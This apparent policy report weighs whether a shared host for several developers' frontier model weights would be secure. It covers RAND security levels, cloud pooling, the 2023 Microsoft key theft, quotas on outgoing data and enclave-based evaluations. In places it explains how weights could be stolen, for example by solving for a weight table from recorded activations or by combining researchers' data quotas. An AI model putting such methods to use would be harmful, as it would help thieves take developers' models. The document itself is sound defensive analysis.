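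The advice doesn't support a shared host, because it is about one owner's copies of its own file and pooling brings together different owners' files. A developer that keeps copies in three locations, for training, research and customers, would add a fourth by joining the pool, and the fourth would be the only one that its own security team did not run.

RAND's rules on outsiders are stricter still. At SL3, no third-party service has access to the weights, and at SL4, third parties may never enter the protected setup. Taken literally, the SL4 rule means a developer could not deposit its weights with anyone else and remain at SL4.

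RAND probably does allow some outside copies, though. Its list of settings in which models need protection includes "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model. At SL5, it expects those deployments to use tamper-proof modules. It also accepts suppliers with access to sensitive material if their security matches the developer's. RAND therefore seems to require that an outside copy have either protection at least as good as the original's or sealed hardware that its holder cannot open.

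The advice supports a host in two situations. The first is when developers would otherwise send copies to several evaluators. The second, which RAND doesn't discuss, is when a developer retires a model. The developer could give the host a copy and delete all its own. If the host were better protected, the model would be safer than before, and researchers could still study it. But the developer would have to be sure it had found all its old copies, and it would lose the option of bringing the model back quickly.

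### How well developers protect weights now

Developers' security seems to have improved, but not enough to keep out states. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put every company below SL3. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3.

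The difference matters mainly for theft by criminals and insiders, since neither rating offers much protection against a capable state.

Anthropic objected that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems. If so, they could have missed weaknesses as easily as defences. Insiders sometimes know of flaws that nobody has fixed. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a former OpenAI researcher described two vulnerabilities through which a state could have stolen weights, one of which had been reported on the company's internal message channels but left unaddressed.

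Nevo gives two reasons why developers spend too little on security. A developer bears only part of the harm that a theft would cause, and it falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily and they don't. A host would have no products to rush out, so it would not face this competitive pressure. But it would bear even less of the harm from a theft than a developer does, unless its contracts made it liable for the developers' losses.

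By these ratings, a host would need to reach about SL3 to be at least as secure as OpenAI or Anthropic. RAND's benchmark suggests that a fairly small organisation could do this. A host with 100 employees would need 24 security staff, while a developer with 5,000 would need 250. Protecting the weights from states would require a higher level of security than either company has yet reached.

### A host weaker than, equal to or stronger than its depositors

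The contest model let attackers choose how hard to try. It is also worth holding the attackers' effort fixed and changing only the security levels. Suppose a state's operation has a 90% chance of success against an SL2 site, 60% against SL3 and 12% against SL4. These numbers are again invented. The state makes one attempt on the developer and one on the host, and the outcomes are independent. The developer's chance of losing its weights is then:

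| | No host | SL2 host | SL3 host | SL4 host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at SL3 | 60% | 96% | 84% | 65% |
| Developer at SL4 | 12% | 91% | 65% | 23% |

Storing weights with a host whose security is weaker than the developers' own is a bad idea, because it would expose the weights to criminal groups that the developers already keep out.

A host with the same security level as the developer still raises the risk of theft from 60% to 84%, because it gives the thief a second chance to steal the weights. It is also a more efficient target. If every operation has the same odds of success, one operation against a host with five models yields as many stolen models, on average, as five operations against five developers.

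With an SL4 host, the developer's risk of theft rises only from 60% to 65%. The research may justify that increase, particularly if the host's experts also help the developers find weaknesses in their own security. Hosting the weights there still doesn't make them safer, because the developer's own copy stays behind SL3 defences.

Even the SL4 host would be as attractive a target as a single SL3 developer, because a 12% chance of stealing five models gives the state the same expected gain of 0.6 models per operation. In general, if operations cost the same and the models are equally valuable, a host with n models has to cut the attacker's chance of success to 1/n of the chance at a single developer to be no more attractive. If the models are close substitutes, a smaller reduction is enough.

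As the second row of the table shows, moving from SL3 to SL4 reduces a developer's risk from 60% to 12% if it has not deposited its weights, but only from 84% to 65% if an SL3 host holds a copy. A developer planning to move up a level would therefore want the host to move up first, or the right to withdraw its weights and check that the host had deleted them. The six-month switch to SL5 that the SL5 Task Force wants would do little to protect a developer's weights if a host holding a copy needed three years to follow.

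Depositors will also start from different security levels. An SL3 host might be as secure as OpenAI and much more secure than a less careful company. A thief who wanted only the less careful company's model would have no reason to attack the host, so the deposit would add little to that company's risk. Most of the added risk would fall on the developers whose own sites were hardest to break into.

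A research host could plausibly be more secure than a developer for the same money. RAND considers off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice insufficient to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Developers need that connection because they sell access to their models online, but a research host could do without it. The host could also shut down for a week to investigate a suspicious cable, which a company with millions of customers would hesitate to do. It would not train frontier models, so it would avoid the huge flows of data between machines that make isolation difficult for developers. Money and isolation still wouldn't guarantee that the guards did their jobs, as the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 uranium store showed.

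What a host can't do without is visitors, and they are the main reason why its defences might be weaker than its budget suggests.

### White-box research at an isolated site

RAND's interface rules are largely meant to prevent the freedom that white-box access gives researchers. Many popular tools for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) fail RAND's SL3 benchmark because they give the user full access to the weights.

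Allowing retraining also creates a risk of theft. To train a model, a researcher defines a "loss", a number that measures how badly the model is doing. RAND warns that if users can define any loss and see the result, an engineer can easily use it to extract the weights. For example, if the code can refer to individual weights, the engineer could set the loss to the value of one weight, then repeat this for the others. An interface that permits only approved losses is safer, but it no longer offers full white-box access.

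A limit on outgoing data lets researchers work freely inside the site, as long as they leave most of their data there. RAND gives the example of 1 GB per researcher per month. If a model has 100 layers, computes 10,000 numbers (activations) in each layer for every token (a word or part of a word), and stores each number in two bytes, the activations for one token take up 2 MB. The quota would then cover the activations for 500 tokens, or about 375 words.

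The results of research are usually much smaller. A probe, a simple detector that researchers train on activations, might need one number for each of the 10,000 activations in a layer, which would take up 20 KB. Researchers could do serious work under a tight limit on data leaving the site if the host gave them enough computing power and storage there. But other scientists would find it harder to check the work, since they would have to come to the host to see the raw data.

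Quotas would need to be strict, because researchers could combine them. RAND suggests limiting how many accounts have a quota, for example to 50. Together, the users of those accounts could take out 50 GB a month, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take them 20 months. RAND also advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, since a thief can compress the weights or take only some of them. Then 50 colluding researchers, or one intruder with all their passwords, would need two months.

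The SL5 Task Force's draft is stricter about what researchers can do inside. Models that need SL5 protection stay in sealed-off sections of an isolated network, and researchers have to do interpretability work there. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding in these sections. Staff have to test and digitally sign every program before it can run near the weights. Interpretability researchers often try something, look at the result and change the code a minute later. If each review took a day, an evaluator with 20 working days would get about 20 rounds of experiments. Researchers could save some of that time by developing their methods on a less sensitive model outside the sealed section and submitting only finished code.

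RAND's sealed room may suit a host better. At SL3, engineers can run any code and look at anything there, because the walls and the searches at the door provide the protection. RAND calls this approach promising for the most flexible work, but costly and hard to scale. Even at SL5, it expects some interpretability research to happen on a completely isolated network.

Keeping the weights on an isolated network in a sealed room makes security depend less on checking code and more on checking people. RAND would give at most 50 people direct access to the weights on such a network, and some of its experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the total number of people with any access fell to the low tens. The host's own staff would count toward these limits. Under the SL5 Task Force's rules, anyone without the highest clearance needs a cleared escort at all times. People with the higher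 clearances must report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs and notify the site about travel. These requirements would affect many university researchers, who have second jobs and work with colleagues abroad.

The restrictions address a real danger. RAND's experts estimated that bribery or persuasion of an arbitrary target has a 60% to 80% chance of success when attempted by a major criminal group or in a leading state's standard operation, and over 80% in such a state's top-priority operations. The person approached may not realise who is asking, because a spy can pose as a campaigner for openness or a colleague with an interesting collaboration. Outside researchers who believe AI companies are too secretive might find such an approach persuasive.

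Visitors can also learn algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better, and no data limit will stop them from leaving with that knowledge. These insights are harder to contain than weights, which are digital files that an owner can centralise and secure, according to RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). The report notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to convey some insights. A researcher who studied five developers' models at one host could learn design secrets from each, and rival companies might worry about that as much as about theft of the weights.

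Tamper-proof modules would solve part of the problem. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked priorities for *AI Security Priorities*, placing a secure weight module eighth in importance and encrypted computing with secure enclaves fourth. A developer could give a host its model in such a module, and neither the host's staff nor a thief who took it should be able to read the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. Its design allows only inference (running the model) and restricted fine-tuning, so it would suit evaluators who test behaviour or retrain a model in approved ways. Researchers who need to read and change the internals would still have to work on the isolated network, where the weights are easier to steal.

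## Clouds and government machines that already run several developers' closed models

Some companies already hold competing developers' closed weights. Developers sell much of their AI through cloud companies, and the three largest cloud companies all offer models from several rival developers. Amazon's service is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google's is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, according to ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up*.

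### Which rivals share a cloud

In early November 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, listed models from 19 developers in *Models at a glance*, its Bedrock catalogue. Closed models on the list included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7. Many of the other models, such as DeepSeek's, have public weights, so there is no need to steal them. Google's only entries were from its open Gemma family, not its closed Gemini models.

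Some of the closed models would be especially dangerous if stolen. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Cyber to research software vulnerabilities and reproduce attacks on them, and AWS offers it only to eligible customers.

This pooling grew quickly in 2026. Only Microsoft had been allowed to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud, but OpenAI renegotiated that contract in late April (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A day later, AWS announced their arrival on Bedrock in *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026). In August, Google Cloud's partner models included Claude and Grok but none from OpenAI or Meta. By late November, it had added previews of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder.

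OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are therefore on sale in all three clouds. That doesn't prove all three hold the weights, since a cloud provider can sell access to a model that runs on another company's machines.

Amazon is the clearest about where the models run. According to AWS's *Security* guidance for people building AI applications, every model on Bedrock runs on infrastructure that AWS owns and manages. Google is less explicit, and its list of models does not specify where the weights are. But customers send their prompts to Google's own endpoints, and Google promises not to share prompts or answers with third parties, which suggests that Google runs the partner models itself.

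In May 2026, Claude in Microsoft Foundry still ran on machines that Anthropic managed, according to Microsoft Learn. Customers can now choose to have Azure, Microsoft's cloud, process their prompts on its own chips instead, as Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported. This option must involve a copy of the weights on Microsoft's hardware, in a building Microsoft supplies. But Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic still operates the model there.

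| | Bedrock | Google's Agent Platform | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers of frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Whose machines run the models | Amazon's | Probably Google's | Microsoft's, or Anthropic's if the customer chooses that option for Claude |
| Who operates them | Amazon | Probably Google | Anthropic for Claude |
| Can the developer see customers' prompts? | No | No | Anthropic can for Claude |

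The last row affects security as well as privacy. On Foundry, Anthropic's automatic safeguards can flag content for its staff to review, according to InfoQ (2026). This lets Anthropic watch for misuse of its model, but it requires a connection between two companies' systems that both companies have to defend.

### From delivery of the weights to an answer

Bedrock is the best documented of the three services. AWS keeps the developers apart by giving each its own account, a separately administered space with its own storage and permissions. The steps below combine descriptions from different years, so some details may have changed.

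1. The developer uploads its model. An older edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock User Guide* describes an "escrow account" for each developer. Bedrock's inference account, which answers customers, may call the models in escrow, but the escrow account has no permission to reach into Bedrock's accounts.
2. AWS deploys the model in an account that it reserves for that developer's models. The developer cannot enter this account, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Poolside, a developer of AI for programming, confirms this from the other side: its models sit encrypted in a Bedrock account that it has no access to.
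3. A customer sends a prompt over an encrypted connection. Bedrock checks the customer's identity and permissions and logs the request.
4. Bedrock passes the prompt to the runtime, the software that runs the model. The runtime gets the weights from storage in a separate account, according to AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024). It presumably keeps them loaded between requests, because reading a huge file for every prompt would be far too slow.
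5. The model computes an answer, and Bedrock returns it to the customer. Poolside adds that the machine storing its model can only respond to requests and cannot open a connection to the outside.

Even customers who retrain a model do so through Bedrock, and AWS keeps the result.

AWS's own staff are harder to exclude, because somebody has to maintain the machines. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes how Mantle, its newest system for running models, is designed to run without human access. Mantle has none of the usual tools for logging in remotely, so AWS staff can manage it only through automated systems and restricted commands. It runs only software with a valid digital signature, and the programs that handle weights must also provide cryptographic proof that they haven't been altered.

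### How much of this protects the weights

AWS wrote most of these promises for customers who worry about their prompts. The same measures protect weights while a model is running, since a technician who can't log in can't copy them. But a promise that nobody can read customers' data doesn't automatically cover the stored weights, which belong to the developer. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS aimed to give the infrastructure's operator no access to model weights, but that goal concerned weights customers bring to AWS themselves.

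There are also exceptions for prompts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS normally keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review whatever an automatic filter flags. A thief who got into that store would find no weights, but could use a large collection of a model's answers for distillation.

Outsiders have checked some of AWS's security. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* lists several standard audits and certifications, including one for use by US government agencies. In 2023, the security firm NCC also reviewed Nitro, which isolates customers' programs on AWS machines, according to a presentation by AWS (2026). That review predates Mantle. None of these checks translates into one of RAND's security levels.

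Bedrock also increases the number of copies of a model's weights. AWS offers Grok 4.6 in every region where Bedrock operates, and each region is a separate group of data centres. Some regions may forward prompts elsewhere, but several probably hold the weights. When a customer fine-tunes a model, Bedrock copies the original and trains the copy. A developer that sells through clouds would find it hard to follow RAND's advice to keep few copies.

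Separate accounts isolate developers' models less than separate buildings or even separate machines would, because one company administers all the accounts, using the same identity systems and much of the same software. If a thief steals one developer's password, the boundaries between accounts should limit the damage to that developer. They may not hold if the thief gains control of the system that manages access to the accounts.

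### Government machines

The US government also has closed weights on its machines, though public sources don't show that any one government site holds weights from several developers. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share it. The announcement covered only OpenAI's models.

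Classified clouds are a more likely place for pooling. In 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Later that year Anthropic, AWS and the software company Palantir announced that agencies could use Claude on AWS systems approved for secret data. The clouds belong to different companies, so this isn't evidence of pooling either. Even if one classified network offers several developers' models, the models could run in different data centres.

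These deployments show that developers will let their weights run inside someone else's secure facility if the customer is important enough, but a research host would have less to offer them.

### The stolen Microsoft key

The clearest example of a shared cloud failing at many organisations at once is the summer 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, investigated it in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

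When someone logs in to an online service, an identity system typically issues a token, a digital pass that the person's browser shows to the service. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the service checks the signature. Anyone who steals the key can forge a token for any user without knowing a password.

In May and June 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that the US Cyber Safety Review Board linked to the Chinese government, forged login tokens with a stolen key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key was for personal accounts, such as Outlook.com, and should not have worked for company and government accounts. But Microsoft had published the valid keys for both kinds of account in one place, and its email software did not check that a token was signed with the right kind of key. The stolen key could therefore open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's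 email service for organisations, anywhere in the world.

The group used this access selectively, breaking into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft learned of the break-in from the State Department, whose security team had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. The alert went off on 15 June, and the department told Microsoft the next day. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft at the time provided only to customers with a more expensive licence, so victims without that licence could not have spotted the intrusion this way.

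The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed. It replaced such keys by hand, and stopped altogether after that process caused a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic warning that an old key was still in use. The board also found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked.

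Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but could not establish how or when the group got the key. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably ended up in a file saved after a software crash. It later found no such file containing the key, but did not correct its public account until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

The theft is evidence that a large budget does not guarantee good security. Microsoft was one of the richest companies in the world, and governments were among its customers. It stopped replacing keys partly because an outage is expensive for a service that millions of people depend on. A research host would not face that pressure.

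The comparison with weights is limited because email is meant to leave the server whenever its owner asks for it, and weights are not. A forged customer token on Bedrock would let a thief send prompts at somebody else's expense, but not download the weights. Stealing them would require the credentials of the internal programs that read them from storage, and the thief would then have to move far more data than 60,000 emails. The email theft shows how a flaw in a shared identity system can defeat the separation between customers, but not how likely such a flaw is to expose weights.

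Detecting a theft can also depend on who can see the logs. The State Department caught the intruders because it could monitor its own mailboxes. A developer on Bedrock might not be able to catch intruders this way, because it cannot enter the account that holds its weights or read the service's logs. AWS may give developers other warnings under private contracts. A research host could do better by sending each depositor a live record of every access to its weights.

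The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides little evidence about the theft of closed weights, because most of the models there are public.

### A new concentration or a small addition

A spy could already find several developers' weights in one place without a research host. If the clouds hold the weights of the models they sell, OpenAI and Anthropic each have copies with three outside companies, and the host would be the fourth. One more copy could still raise the risk of theft.

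Having copies of a developer's weights on several clouds may only slightly reduce the risk that another host adds. Suppose the developer and three clouds each have an independent 10% chance of losing the weights to theft. The chance of at least one theft is 34%, and adding a host with the same 10% chance raises it to 41%. Without the clouds, the host would raise it from 10% to 19%. The cloud copies therefore reduce the risk the host adds from 9 percentage points to about 7.

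The reduction is even smaller if the clouds are well defended. With a 1% chance of theft at each cloud, adding the host raises the total risk from about 13% to 21%. The extra copy adds little risk only if the weights will probably leak anyway, and that is not a good reason to feel comfortable about depositing them.

The argument is stronger for correlated loss, in which one break-in exposes several developers' weights. A cloud-wide failure could already cause this, so the host would not create the possibility. An attacker who wants several models at once would presumably choose the easiest place to steal them. That would not be the host if it were harder to rob than all three clouds, but a weaker host would be the easiest target despite its small size.

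Google sells its closed Gemini models mainly through its own cloud, so depositing them with a host would be a bigger change for Google than for Anthropic or OpenAI. The models on the clouds' public lists are ones that developers have decided to sell, at least to selected customers. If researchers also wanted unreleased models, or versions without safety training, a host might hold the only copies outside the developer.

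### Budget, staff and white-box users

A research host could not match a cloud company's spending on security. AWS launched Nitro in 2017 and only in 2026 added a component mathematically proven to keep customers' programs apart. The cloud companies also have a lot to lose from a theft. A serious theft from Bedrock, for example, would damage Amazon's own business and two developers it partly owns. Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, plans to invest another $35 billion, and has a large stake in Anthropic.

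But a host would not have to pay for all of that work itself, because AWS lets any customer use the hardware checks that Mantle relies on to prove which software a machine is running. Related techniques, such as secure enclaves, might hide the weights from the host as well.

A host would have far fewer employees than a cloud company, so a spy would have fewer people to bribe. AWS has tried to reduce the risk from its large staff by removing their ability to log in. A small host would find this harder because its technicians would have to repair unusual experiments and help visitors use the models, little of which they could automate.

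The biggest difference is that Bedrock has no white-box users. Its customers send prompts or ask Bedrock to fine-tune a model for them. Because the service performs the same few operations millions of times, it can run without login tools and allow only approved programs. A host that let researchers run their own code on a model would have to give up much of what makes Mantle secure, or add protections that a cloud doesn't need, such as a sealed room.

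The host could instead operate inside a cloud that already stores the weights. Researchers would work on a copy in a separate account, under rules agreed with the developer. No new company would need to build a data centre. The arrangement would still create another copy of the weights and give a new group of people access to it. It would also expose the host to any flaw in the cloud's shared systems and rule out the complete isolation from the internet that RAND calls for at its highest security level.

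Such a host would also be hard to call neutral. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own AI models, and each could cut off researchers whose findings embarrassed it or a company it had invested in.

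## Evaluation inside encrypted hardware without handing over the weights

A research host that rented machines from a cloud company would have to trust that company, because whoever runs a computer can normally read what is in its memory. Secure enclaves remove most of that access, so a host could run a model that neither the cloud company nor the host's own technicians could easily copy.

### How an enclave keeps its operator out

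A developer can encrypt weights on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. On an ordinary machine, the readable weights are then in memory, where an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can copy them. An enclave encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only when the processor needs it. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protects the data even if an attacker controls the operating system.

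Encryption doesn't tell the developer what the enclave will do with the weights, since a program inside could send them straight to a thief. The developer therefore needs proof of which programs are running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a check that goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise that chip's signature.
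2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short digital fingerprint, and changing a single character of a program changes it.
3. The developer sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints and the random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Engineers call this report an attestation.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software it has approved.
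5. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights, or the key to an encrypted copy already at the site, over a connection that only this enclave can read. Otherwise it sends nothing.

A fingerprint is useful only if the developer knows which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want enclaves to run software that anyone can rebuild from public source code, because every rebuild from the same code produces the same fingerprint. The lowest layers of the chip's software are secret, so everyone has to trust the chip maker for those.

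If all this works, the operator could read the weights only by colluding with the chip maker. That is less reassuring when the operator and the chip maker are the same company. *Attestable Audits* (2025), for example, ran safety benchmarks in AWS's Nitro Enclaves, where AWS supplies both the enclave technology and the data centre.

An attestation also identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers never to trust data that the fingerprints don't cover. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave.) For example, if the fingerprints left out a settings file, an attacker could edit that file and change how an approved program behaves.

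### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a closed Google model inside an enclave. Google wanted to keep its weights from the evaluators, who wanted to keep their questions from Google because a developer that has seen a test can train on it, even by accident.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, had tested the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. That test used only public material (GPT-2, an old model, and a few rows of a biology dataset), whereas in 2026 both sides had secrets to protect.

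| Participant | What it contributed | What the enclave hid from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the code that runs it | The evaluators' prompts and the model's answers |
| Google Cloud | The enclave, with one Nvidia H100 chip | The prompts and answers |
| OpenMined | PySyft, the program that managed the exchange | The prompts and the weights |
| MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks | Unused prompts from its AILuminate safety test | The weights |
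| AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing | Staff to run the MLCommons test and grade the answers | The weights |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | A second test, with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore | The weights |

PySyft collected each side's code and secret files inside the enclave and ran the code only after both sides approved. Either side could hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts used only approved functions that could not send data out. The party that started the enclave could turn it off but had no other special power.

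AVERI's prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and it gave Google a confidential report on them, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but nobody published a safety score.

The pilot did not provide white-box access. The evaluators sent prompts and read answers, as they could have through Google's ordinary service, but without showing Google the prompts. They also could not inspect all of Google's code. To allow that, Google would have had to rebuild the model from open-source components, which the team judged too much work. AVERI knew about this gap and accepted it. In addition, outsiders could not exactly rebuild the versions of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

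These gaps weakened the evaluators' protection against Google. They hardly affected the security of the weights, because Google was running its own model in its own cloud. If Anthropic deposited weights in the same setup, however, it would depend on Google, a competitor, to confirm that Google's machines were safe. The pilot shows that an enclave can run a closed commercial model for outsiders, but it is weak evidence that developers would trust an enclave in someone else's building.

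Flash-Lite was also an easy first model because it fit on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* warned that current enclave systems generally don't suit the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of machines. In their experience, legal agreements and code review now slow such evaluations more than the computing does.

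### Reading a model's internals

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, proposes using an enclave to look for abilities that a model hides or dangerous knowledge that its developer failed to remove. Its design has three main parts:

- Enclave hardware, which the paper considers ready for production use.
- A standard interface that gives evaluators measurements of what happens inside the model but never the weights themselves.
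- A controlled exit for data, which limits how much an evaluator could use to reconstruct the model.

The paper uses a formal threat model to set out what the system must withstand, and analyzes the risks that would remain. The interface is still only a design, so the paper proposes a limited-scope pilot facility to examine safety-critical claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

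Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has a similar design and has tested part of it. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report on the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written for Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used. Under the design, evaluators could record a model's activations and change them to steer its behaviour. They could also see which of its "experts" handle each input and measure how small changes to the input affect the output. They could not download the weights or retrain the model, so they would have less than full white-box access.

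An evaluator might work out the weights from permitted measurements. The enclave doesn't address this threat, but the interface and the exit limit do.

Much of a model's computation consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to get a new list y = Wx. Suppose each list has 10,000 numbers, so the table has 100 million weights. An evaluator who records x and y for 10,000 sufficiently different inputs can use the x lists as the columns of a square table X and the y lists as the columns of a square table Y. Then Y = WX, so the evaluator can calculate all 100 million weights exactly as W = YX⁻¹, even though the interface never showed them.

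If the other safeguards fail, the exit limit still caps how much a thief can take. At two bytes per weight, the table takes up 200 MB, and a thief has to get roughly that much data out however the code inside disguises it. A 1-terabyte model is the size of 5,000 such tables, so a 1 GB limit would let a thief take about five of them, or 0.1% of the model. The thief could take more by compressing the weights first, if that were possible.

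Pour Demain's tests suggest that the slowdown from encryption itself is tolerable. Running GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia chips took 33% to 38% longer with encryption on when tools for reading the model's internals were attached. Ordinary use would take about 5% to 7% longer.

The tools cause most of the difference. Normally the main processor sends the AI chips a whole sequence of instructions at once, but the tools require it to send each instruction separately so that they can copy the activations along the way. This multiplies the number of messages between the processor and the chips, all of which have to be encrypted. In one of the tests, the tools alone made the model about 3.5 times slower, and encryption raised that to 4.9 times. A host would spend far more computing power on the white-box research itself than on hiding the weights during it.

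### Where the weights end up

The ICML design can be deployed in three layouts that distribute trust differently, which should make it acceptable to more developers. Whether a layout gathers weights in one place depends on whose machines run the enclave and whether the weights stay there between tests. The table compares four general arrangements rather than the paper's three layouts.

| Arrangement | Are several developers' weights in one place? |
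|---|---|
| Enclave on the developer's own machines | No |
| Enclave in a rented cloud, deleted after each test | Only while tests of different models overlap |
| Shared host that stores encrypted weights permanently | Yes, but readable only inside an enclave during a test |
| Shared host without enclaves | Yes, and the host can read them |

The Gemini pilot belongs in the first row. The arrangement in the last row resembles a "trusted third party". *TRUCE* (2024) compares that approach with an encrypted hub, where the developer and the evaluator each encrypt their files so that only the enclave can decrypt them.

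Deleting the files after each test would avoid a permanent collection, but each developer would have to send several terabytes again before every experiment, and researchers could not count on an old model still being available. A host that stored the encrypted files could start a test as soon as it received the key. What a thief could do with the files would then depend on who held that key.

### Separate keys for each developer

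In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells enclave services, released a standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which lets a developer send out encrypted weights and set the conditions for unlocking them. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), an enclave requests a single-use challenge from a program called a key broker before running the model. The broker checks the attestation, including whether the chip's certificate is still valid, and then encrypts the weights' key so that only that enclave can read it. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change, but this doesn't protect weights a thief has already decrypted.

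OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two clouds, but its public demonstration runs the broker and the model's side in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence in place of a real chip's attestation and a placeholder for the key. The 91 public tests also use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. They show that the rules work as written, but a developer would have to repeat the exchange on the host's actual machines before depositing anything.

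A host could run one key broker for all five developers, or each developer could run its own. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 10% chance of copying all five developers' encrypted files from the host and an independent 10% chance of breaking into any given key broker.

| | One shared broker | Five separate brokers |
|---|---|---|
| A given developer loses its weights | 1% | 1% |
| At least one developer does | 1% | 4.1% |
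| All five do | 1% | 0.0001% |

Separate brokers make a correlated loss 10,000 times less likely without changing any single developer's risk. The risk the host adds is also lower than 4.1%, because each developer would probably keep its broker at its own site, near the original weights, and a thief who could break into the broker might be able to steal the originals anyway.

A key is much easier to smuggle out than a model, though. It might be 32 bytes long, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte by years would not stop a thief from sending out the key. A thief could take the key from a well-guarded developer and the encrypted file from a careless host. The host would therefore have to guard the encrypted files almost as carefully as readable ones. Developers could reduce the danger by keeping their keys in tamper-resistant devices that never release them unencrypted.

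### One flaw that exposes every developer

Separate keys don't help if the enclave fails, because every developer sends its key there. Suppose a thief who breaks into the host has a 5% chance of also being able to defeat the enclaves, and stays until all five models are loaded. The chance of losing all five this way is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the chance of losing them through five separate key thefts. With separate brokers, almost all the remaining risk of losing models together comes from the shared hardware and software.

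Even so, 0.5% is a twentieth of the 10% chance at a host that stored readable weights. On these assumptions, the enclaves reduce what most thieves could steal, including a technician with a password or a criminal gang with a stolen login. They do much less against a state that can break them, since it would still find five models in one building.

Such a state could attack at several points, including the chip maker. If somebody stole the keys that the manufacturer uses to certify its chips, they could create certificates for chips that don't exist and pass every developer's check. Those keys are already valuable because other companies use the same chips to protect customers' data, so a research host would add little to the motive for stealing them. But a thief might save them for the most valuable target, which could be a host with five frontier models.

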